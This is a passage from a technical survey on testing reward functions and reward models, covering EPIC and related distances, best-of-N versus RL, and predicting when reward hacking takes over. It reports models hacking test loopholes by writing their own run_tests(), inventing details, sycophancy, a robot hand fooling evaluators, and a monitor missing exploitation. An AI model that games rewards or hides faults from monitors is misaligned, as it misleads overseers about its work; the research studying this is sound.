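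*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judgment and optimized language models against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. For the same divergence from the starting policy, best-of-N raised the reward more than reinforcement learning did. But plotting the large model's score against the small model's gave similar curves for both methods. Best-of-N was therefore a reasonable guide to how much of an apparent improvement was real, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher score from the large model.

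Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test their prediction about sycophancy. They took factual questions that included a user's wrong belief, and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, selecting the best of N ordinary answers made agreement more common as N grew, while on the others it made agreement less common. A language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting policy, but the researchers reported this only for all prompts together, so the result does not confirm the prediction for each group.

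### What reinforcement learning finds beyond the samples

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-N with full training on the same rewards. The study used small language models from the Qwen and Llama families and measured true quality by the average score of two stronger reward models. In one test, the questions concerned 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and companies. The Qwen-based reward model scored the starting policies' answers 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher when they invented details than when they admitted uncertainty. After training on that reward, the policies invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%.

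The scores also correctly predicted that sycophancy would not grow. The reward models gave similar scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that did not, and training barely changed how often the policies followed such suggestions. But the rewards were still wrong, because the sycophantic answers were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower on the measure of true quality. Checking only whether a bad outcome will grow can miss a reward that fails to discourage it.

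The effect of training on the Llama-based reward model was harder to predict. On the Qwen starting policy's answers, it gave invented details and honest uncertainty the same average score, so the rule would predict little change. After training, the policy invented details in 17% of cases, down from 83%. It also failed to answer 67% of ordinary factual questions, up from 10%, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. By then, the reward model scored these deflections well above invented details. The starting policy probably gave too few of them for the preference to show in its average scores.

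Best-of-N also failed to reveal a fault in how the reward treated formatting. Wang, Du and colleagues rescored answers with the formatting removed to measure how much formatting contributed to reward that true quality did not justify. By the end of training a Qwen policy on the Qwen-based reward, formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in unjustified reward. Selecting from as many as 256 answers showed no such effect. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the starting policy already gives, while reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes at every step.

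*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared a text-to-image model before and after training on an automatic check of whether the picture matched the prompt. When prompts didn't specify where objects should be, a person looking through three images from the original model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while 92% of single images from the trained model were correct. The study concerns desirable behavior, but training could make undesirable behavior common in the same way, even if a few samples from the starting policy show little of it.

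### Predicting when a fault takes over

A rare fault is easy to miss in a sample. If it appears in 0.16% of rollouts, a sample of 512 has a 44% chance of containing no examples. Researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). The word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and reached half the stories after 18 steps, while "forgotten" started at 7.81% and did so after 11.

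For words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency made the word take over three to five steps sooner. Exponential growth would produce this pattern, because a word that starts twice as common is always one doubling ahead. These results suggest that a developer could use how often a fault occurs at the start to estimate when it will take over.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that this does not work in a more realistic setting. They trained language models to solve programming problems with a known loophole in the tests. In the main version, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the answer but did not provide the function, so a model could write its own version that accepted a wrong solution. The reward was 0.5 if the code compiled, plus 3 if it passed either the real tests or the faulty check. They defined the onset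 of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole.

A policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach this point than one that hacked less. For the same starting policy, the onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and it differed even between runs with identical settings. In a related experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B hacked at a rate of 0.03 on programming problems outside its training tasks before reinforcement learning and 0.17 afterward.

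The growth rule explains part of the SimHack result. A correct solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5 points, so both should become more common as ordinary failures become rarer, as happened with successes and wrong-drawer openings. But under the rule, the ratio between equally rewarded answers to the same problem stays constant, so the rule cannot explain why hacks overtake correct solutions. The rule treats each problem separately, while in real training, a hack that earns reward on one problem can make the model more likely to hack on others.

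Deng and colleagues built a simulator to capture this effect. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which the researchers first estimate from the starting policy's rollouts. A simulated training step then has three parts:

1. Choose the problems that the training plan schedules for this step.
2. Draw outcomes for each problem at random, using its current probabilities.
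3. Update the probabilities for all problems, according to the outcomes and their rewards.

The simulator learns the update rule from real training runs. One part of the rule strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made to a problem's probabilities, and another adds changes caused by outcomes on that problem or others. Running the simulation many times gives a range of likely onset times for an untried training plan.

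The researchers collected 325 training runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets across the plans was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies so much between runs. Both methods had zero error on one plan, probably because hacking never took over within the allotted steps. Without that plan, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

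Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. Four orders chosen this way delayed the onset of hacking in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems legitimately before hacking took over. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did.

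SimHack needs several completed training runs on the same pool of problems, in addition to the starting policy's rollouts. Its rewards were also programmed rather than learned. The researchers knew the loophole in advance and could detect each hack with a program, and a successful hack always earned as much as a correct solution. A learned reward can score two examples of the same fault very differently, and no one has yet tested whether the simulator can predict when exploiting such a fault will become dominant.

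## What a policy's rollouts hide about the reward

Training a policy and scoring the starting policy's rollouts both test a reward only on behavior that some policy produces. Gleave and colleagues argue that testing the trained policy can lead a developer to reject a good reward because training failed to optimize it, which they call a false negative. It can also lead the developer to approve a wrong reward because its errors did not affect the policy's behavior in the test environment, which they call a false positive.

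### When the true reward comes last

Ranking rewards by the rollouts of the policies they train can put the true reward last. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained policies in Bouncing Balls, a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. Policies trained on the true reward earned an average true return of 9.6. Policies trained on an equivalent reward, shaped to guide the agent toward the goal, earned 12.0. Policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned 10.8, although this reward was the least accurate of the learned rewards.

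The likely reason is that the true reward is given only when the agent gets near the goal, so an untrained agent gets little guidance from it. More training or a better algorithm might have closed the gap. A partial check for a training failure is to score a good demonstration with the same reward. If the demonstration outscores the trained policy, training has not maximized the reward, so the policy's behavior is weak evidence against the reward.

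### A reward with two outcomes swapped

The second error is harder to notice because nothing looks wrong. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. Suppose the user and the learned reward value them as follows:

| State | Value to the user | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

While the agent can reach A, the best policy under either reward goes there, so the regret is 0 and every rollout looks perfect. If something later blocks the way to A, a policy that is optimal for the same learned reward goes to C. The user then gets 0 instead of the 5 available at B, so the regret is 5.

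A rollout that ends in state A shows only that A has the highest reward. With three states, two of the six possible rankings put A first. With ten states, 362,880 rankings put A first, and the rollout is consistent with all of them.

Weaker optimization can reveal more of the reward's ranking of the states. Suppose the starting policy visits the three states equally often and developers train it with a penalty for moving away from that policy. By the formula for penalized training, with a penalty weight of β = 5, the trained policy visits A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%. An observer would see the agent choose C, the worst state, more often than B, the second-best. With β = 1, the policy visits A more than 99% of the time, which leaves almost no evidence of how the reward ranks B and C.

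Whether the swap matters depends on what the developer wants from the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes weak measures of accuracy, which require only that the learned reward has the same best action as the true one, from strong measures, which require the whole structure of the reward to match. The swapped reward passes the weak measure and fails the strong one. A trained policy's performance depends only on the top-ranked runs, so *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a broader test that compares how the learned and true rewards rank a varied set of recorded runs. The order of B and C matters most to a developer who expects the environment to change.

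### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to detect such differences without training a policy. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution over transitions, such as the transitions in recordings of a policy that acts at random.
2. Remove any potential shaping from both rewards.
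3. Calculate the correlation between the two resulting rewards over the coverage distribution, and convert it to a distance.

The second step replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. To see why this removes shaping, suppose R includes the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential. The formula then adds

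[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − [γ²m − γm] = 0.

The potential cancels, whatever Φ is. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

The third step uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores positive rescaling. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the three-state example, the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, so the second step subtracts the average of 5. The true reward becomes (5, 0, −5) and the learned one (5, −5, 0). If the coverage distribution weights all three states equally, the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5, so the comparison detects the swap even while A is reachable.

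But suppose the coverage distribution includes only A and B. Both rewards score A above B. Any two rewards that put two states in the same order correlate perfectly on those states, so the distance is 0 despite the fault at C.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and π* and π̂ policies that are optimal for each. If G is the expected true return, then

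G(π*) − G(π̂) ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · D(R,R̂) / (1 − γ).

The term ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the two policies' behavior. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If a policy can make a transition to which the coverage distribution assigns zero probability, no finite K satisfies this condition and the guarantee does not apply.

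The guarantee applies to any environment where the condition holds, including one not yet built, whereas a rollout test measures regret only in the environment where it is run. However, the bound is very loose. For a gridworld with nine states and five actions, uniform coverage gives a K of up to 405. With K = 405 and γ = 0.99, the bound on regret is 648,000 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward. At a distance of 0.27, this is far higher than any loss the agent could suffer. The theorem shows that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can't be used to certify a typical learned reward as safe.

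The condition on K is also hard to check, because a developer would need to know where the optimal policies go, which usually requires training them. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions.

A large distance does not guarantee a large loss either. If an environment moved the agent at random regardless of the agent's actions, every policy would do equally well, so even a completely wrong reward would cause no regret.

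### Two rewards with the same best path

Two of Gleave and colleagues' gridworlds show how a difference between rewards can stay hidden in one environment and matter in another. Both are three-by-three grids, and their rewards are called Path and Cliff. When every move works as intended, the two rewards have the same optimal policy, which takes the middle row. Comparing rollouts there would show no difference between the rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

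The difference matters when the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, an agent that slips off the middle row can lose 4 points, so if slips are common enough, the best policy takes the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. Under Path, this detour isn't worthwhile. A developer who tested a robot on a dry floor could therefore approve a reward that ignores a dangerous drop, and discover the mistake only when the floor was wet.

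The comparison also ignores superficial differences between rewards. Another pair, Sparse and Dense, have very different values across the grid, but their distance is 0 because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other.

### Retraining in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the results of training in PointMaze, where the agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by fitting a network directly to the true reward's values, one from comparisons, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations.

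They then trained new policies on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in a version with the wall in a different place. The distances below use transitions from a random policy, and returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
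| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | none | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, using states only | 0.572 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, using states and actions | 0.776 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Anyone who watched only these policies would have approved both rewards. But new policies trained on the same rewards scored between −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies produced but wrong on the different transitions a new policy produces. McKinney and colleagues later found the same pattern in HalfCheetah.

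The EPIC distance separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones before anyone trained a new policy. It also tracked regret closely during reward training. But there were only four finished rewards, and the good ones were clearly better than the bad ones, so the result is little evidence of whether the distance can detect smaller differences. In the maze with the moved wall, the reward learned from comparisons produced better policies than the one fitted to the true values, even though it was about twice as far from the true reward.

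### A mirage behind the wall

To see what could fool their own measure, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one place on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions:

| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage |
|---|---|
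| Policy that acts at random | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | below 0.001 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert goes straight to the goal, so its recordings almost never include the mirage, and on them the Mirage reward looked no different from the true reward. A random policy seldom gets around the wall, so it rarely finds the mirage either. Only the mixture revealed that the reward was wrong, because it switches between expert and random behavior during a run, which takes it past the wall and then off the expert's path.

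The rollout test caught the same fault without that planning. Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the original maze, among the worst results in the experiment, because training drives a policy toward high reward wherever the policy can find it. In the three-state example, rollouts miss the fault because a policy that can reach A never reveals the reward assigned to C. Policy training is therefore good at finding rewards that are too high in reachable places, but poor at revealing mistakes about outcomes the policy has no need to choose. A direct comparison can find either kind of fault, but only where the coverage distribution includes it.

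Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad coverage, in one case by confining a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal. The distance for the reward fitted to true values rose from 0.036 to 0.705, almost as high as for the worse of the two AIRL rewards under that coverage, while Mirage appeared perfect. Narrow coverage can therefore make a good reward look bad and a bad one look good in the same measurement.

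With random coverage, a developer might notice that the estimate of Mirage's distance was unstable. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within about 1% of their averages. Mirage's estimate varied because it depended on whether a sample happened to include a few rare transitions. With expert coverage, the whole interval was below 0.001, so it provided no useful warning.

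Later evidence is less favorable to EPIC as a predictor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward to train better policies. Revision improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and the trained policies' scores was −0.08 across ten robot tasks from Meta-World and 0.08 across tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Choosing among these rewards by EPIC distance would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

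The coverage may be partly responsible, because the distances used only transitions from competent policies, much like the expert coverage that hid the mirage. A simpler explanation is that many different rewards can have the same good policy in one environment, as Path and Cliff do, so a reward can be far from the reference and still train a policy that scores well. The result is a problem for someone who wants to predict a benchmark score, but it does not show that the distant rewards would still work if the environment changed.

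### The missing reference

EPIC compares two rewards, so it can reveal an error only if one of them is right, and developers seldom have a true reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distance measures when researchers have data with true rewards.

Researchers use them this way to compare methods in simulation. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses EPIC on reward models that score camera images against a written goal. In every environment tested, fine-tuning moved the scores substantially closer to the simulator's true reward. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning method improves rewards, but a developer cannot repeat the measurement on a household task that has no true reward.

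Gleave and colleagues propose two substitutes for the true reward. In one, the creators of a benchmark could fit a reference reward to a large amount of human data and measure other rewards against it. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward. If those distances are 0.05 and 0.10, the reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But nobody can measure the second distance without the true reward.

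The other proposal is to learn several rewards by different methods or from different data, and see which ones are close together. Gleave and colleagues think larger groups of similar rewards are more likely to be right, and that inspecting one member could give some assurance about the rest. As with averaging an ensemble, this helps only if the errors are independent. Rewards learned from the same careful drivers could all share the brake-light fault. A large distance between two learned rewards is more informative, because at least one of them must then differ from the true reward on the transitions tested.

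### Possible and impossible transitions

The random draws that remove shaping also pair states that may never follow each other. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward is trained without data on teleportation, so its score for that move is probably arbitrary, but the score still affects the EPIC distance.

A reward built to show the effect equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward itself, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64, close to the value for an unrelated reward. The same problem affected learned rewards in Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target. The EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.165 for a reward learned from comparisons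 and 0.182 for one fitted to known values. Although the first was closer by this measure, policies trained on it had an average return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the second.

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw transitions that are possible or nearly so. It ranked the two Reacher rewards correctly, giving the better one a distance of 0.050 and the worse one 0.064. However, DARD assumes that the environment will not change much, which gives up one of EPIC's main advantages. Transitions that are impossible now can become relevant if the environment changes, for example when a car's brake light breaks. DARD also works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as they do in PointMaze.

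In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees for a given environment. These distances ignore shaping, rescaling and changes that keep each action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 0 for one state and 2 for the other has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so the change cannot affect which policy is best in that environment. EPIC can assign a positive distance to such a pair, while a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

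STARC also covers policies that are not optimal. In the three-state example, a training run that stops early might move the agent from B to C. The learned reward would rise by 5 and the true return would fall by 5, which is half the difference between the best and worst policies. This loss can occur while A is still reachable. A STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss of this kind, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC instead measures the loss relative to the overall size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same.

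Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Estimates were much rougher in Reacher, which has continuous movements. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0. The order was still right, since an exactly opposite reward was estimated at 1.7. All of these measures require a reference reward.

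### Planted faults that training never found

In the three-state example, the fault stayed hidden because the policy could earn more reward from other behavior. Training can also fail to find a fault that would raise the policy's reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with CHERRL, a training setup in which they planted known faults. The reward came from a language model that graded answers against a written rubric. A second grader added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a specific format.

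The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health. They recorded the score without the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit it. The table gives the training step at which this happened:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction tasks | Health tasks |
|---|---|---|
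| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrase | never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Specific format | 301 | never |

In two of the eight runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Its scores with and without the bonus stayed close throughout, and nothing in the rollouts showed that the grader had a fault. Yet the grader would have given the bonus to any answer with the feature.

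The result depended on the tasks as much as on the fault. The policy did not exploit the blessing bonus on instruction tasks, but on health tasks it was the first of the eight to be exploited. The format bonus showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested the blessing bonus only on instruction tasks would have approved the grader and could have trained a health chatbot that ended its answers with blessings.

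Wang and colleagues think the model didn't find the two bonuses because the features were too rare in those kinds of answers, and that longer training might have revealed them. They did not test this, so it is still a guess. The guess fits the formula for penalized training, in which a fault that starts out very rare can remain rare even when it earns a high reward.

The six other runs suggest a related reason for delay. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and self-praise took longest to spread. The words and the blessing phrase were about equally common in both, and they spread much sooner. Features that accompany good answers can spread as those answers become more common, before the bonus has had much effect.

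The number of faults a rollout test reveals therefore depends on its length. A test stopped after 100 steps would have revealed two of the eight faults, and one stopped after 400 would have revealed four. The size of the bonus also affected when exploitation began. For particular words on the health tasks, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

These faults were simple and artificial, and the researchers used only one small model as the policy. Real graders have many biases at once, and a policy could find one while appearing to have found another. But because the researchers planted the faults themselves, they knew that if the policy didn't misbehave, training had missed the fault. In most experiments, the absence of bad behavior could also mean that the reward is sound.

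A fault can also appear in the rollouts without anyone recognizing it. Wang and colleagues gave language models the training records from the six exploited runs without revealing the planted features. A simple monitor that judged each step's answers in isolation flagged none of the three health runs. One of these runs rewarded the words "feel free", which look harmless in a single answer that invites more questions. An agent that compared early answers with later ones could see the phrase becoming more common, and it detected exploitation in all six runs.

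### Approval as both lesson and test

Broader coverage and longer training do not help if the people who judge the policy make the same mistakes as those who trained the reward, an objection Casper and colleagues raise in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When the true reward is unknown, developers usually test a reward model by training a policy and asking people to evaluate what it does. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so failures of the two will be correlated.

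In an example the paper takes from Krakovna and colleagues, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Anyone who evaluated the finished policy from the same angle would have approved it, because the images hid the failure even though it was present in the rollouts.

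A numerical example in the paper shows that this can happen without a deceptive picture. Suppose evaluators always rate a plain answer correctly, at 1. A more ambitious answer is worth 10, but they recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. The plain answer then wins 60% of comparisons, even though the ambitious one has a higher average rating, 4 instead of 1. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will favor plain answers and train a policy to give them. If the same evaluators then compare this policy with one that gives ambitious answers, they will prefer the plain policy 60% of the time, so the test will appear to support the mistaken reward model.

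More time does not always solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries written by a language model missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A reward model trained on such judgments could reward summaries with errors that are hard to see, and people reading the trained policy's summaries would tend to miss the same errors.

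Direct inspection shares part of this weakness. A matched pair can show that a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hesitant correct one, but someone still has to know which answer is correct. A reference reward fitted to the same people's judgments would also include their mistakes, and EPIC would measure how closely another reward matched those mistakes.

The correlation is weaker when testers have evidence that the people training the reward lacked. For the robot hand, a second camera to the side would have shown the gap between the fingers and the object.

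## What knowing the reward does not tell about the trained policy

Rollouts can miss a fault in the reward, but someone who inspects the reward directly still has to predict what training will do, whether or not they find a fault. Accuracy, average error and distance from the true reward all describe a reward function on a chosen set of inputs, while training pushes the policy toward whichever inputs score highest, which may not be in that set.

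### A small average error can permit a large loss

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a limit on a reward model's average error cannot, in general, guarantee low regret. A made-up example with three kinds of answers to one prompt shows why:

| Answer | Share under the starting policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
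| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The learned reward is right for 99.9% of the starting policy's answers and off by 10 for the rest, so its average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But a policy that maximizes this reward gives only the rare answer, so the regret is 1, the largest possible here. If every score were instead off by 0.01, the average error would be the same, but the regret could not exceed 0.02.

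A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps if it is strong enough. By the formula for penalized training, the rare answer's share grows to 1% with a penalty strength of β = 4, to 10% with β = 2 and to 92% with β = 1. A rarer answer can cause the same problem. If it appears once in a million answers and scores 17, the average error is 0.000017, but its share still grows to 93% with β = 1. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Fluri and colleagues found the same mismatch under such a penalty when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

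An inspector who looked up the score of the rare answer would see the fault immediately. But nobody can look up every answer, and a summary of the scores of ordinary answers does not show the fault.

### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

The usual summary for language models is ranking accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well it predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers then optimized the same language model against each reward, using best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning without a penalty. They measured the result as a share of the possible improvement,

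(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the learned reward and π* is the policy optimized for the true one. If training on the true reward raises J from 2 to 5 and training on the learned reward raises it from 2 to 4, the share is two thirds.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helped predict the quality of the policy, but rewards with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Predictions for a single subject were worse. After reinforcement learning, the result on math prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on math prompts, lower than its correlation of 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other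 during reinforcement learning.

A simple model of errors helps explain why equal accuracy can lead to different results. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much the true reward rises, on average, for each point gained on the learned reward. If the noise varies as much as the true score, accuracy is 75% and the true reward rises by half a point on average. In this model, further optimization brings smaller gains but never lowers the true reward. Some of the pairs in the experiment behaved roughly this way. In others with similar accuracy, the true reward declined as optimization continued, probably because the errors were worse among the highest-scoring answers.

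The choice of test answers also matters a great deal. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models on math problems, where anyone can check whether a solution is correct. They first measured overoptimization directly. For each of 500 problems, a language model wrote 1,024 solutions, and the reward model picked the best from larger and larger samples. If f is the curve of true reward, g is the curve of learned reward and x is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the degree of overoptimization is

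γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)|dx / ∫f(x)dx.

A γ of zero means the two rewards rise together. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so the researchers looked for a less demanding test to predict it. They tried 16 designs, three of which appear below. The last two columns give r², the share of the variation in γ that the test score explains, for two starting policies.

| Correct solutions in the test | Incorrect solutions in the test | r², math specialist | r², general model |
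|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One, from a version of GPT-4 without human-feedback training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, from RewardBench 2's predecessor RewardBench, is almost useless for this purpose. Its human-written solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can distinguish them without checking the math. In the third design, a correct solution has to outscore several solutions with different mistakes.

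γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning. However, the test that best predicts γ is not necessarily the one that best predicts those results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the reinforcement learning results, while another reached more than 0.83 with the latter. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against treating γ as the final goal.

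Their results are encouraging for inspection, at least in math, but evidence from broader tasks is less so. *RewardBench 2* notes that better evaluation of reward models has not made them correspondingly more useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. Frick and colleagues respond by fitting a statistical model that predicts the trained policy's performance from several tasks that take less compute. Fitting it still requires some full training runs.

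### One correction, four starting policies

A better test set improves predictions, but no fixed test set can always show how correcting a reward will affect the policy. Suppose a developer finds that a reward favors long answers and subtracts the part that depends on length. The correction might raise the true reward, shift the policy toward some other irrelevant feature, or remove something useful and lower the true reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

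The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and quality. The rewards are:

- true reward = quality;
- learned reward = length + confidence + quality;
- corrected reward = confidence + quality.

In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated. The correction removes the length bias completely there and leaves everything else alone.

The starting policy's answers have the same three features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but the features may now be correlated. If Σ is their correlation matrix and c lists the weights a reward gives them, penalized training moves the average features to Σc/β. Rewarding one feature therefore also raises any feature that tends to accompany it in the starting policy's answers.

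The proof keeps the test set and all three rewards the same, and changes only the correlations in the starting policy. In the table, β = 1, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and each arrow goes from the policy trained on the original learned reward to the policy trained on the corrected one:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average true reward | Outcome |
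|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Confidence shifts and true reward falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length raises quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better, since the length bias was then raising quality by accident. The paper counts any increase or decrease in an irrelevant feature as a side effect. Here confidence falls, but if the starting policy's longer answers were less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction would raise average confidence from 0.5 to 1.

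An inspector who knew all three rewards at every possible input would have the same information in all four rows. The accuracy, the EPIC distance from the true reward, and any limit on regret calculated from that distance would be the same. To predict whether this correction will help, the inspector therefore also needs to know how the starting policy behaves.

Part of the lost reward comes from weaker optimization. Without the length term, the reward varies less, so the same β holds the policy closer to its starting point. In the fourth row, lowering β until the policy moves as far as it did before would reduce the loss from 0.5 to about 0.09. In the third row, it would turn the loss of 0.25 into a gain of 0.25. Ranking tests cannot detect this effect, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

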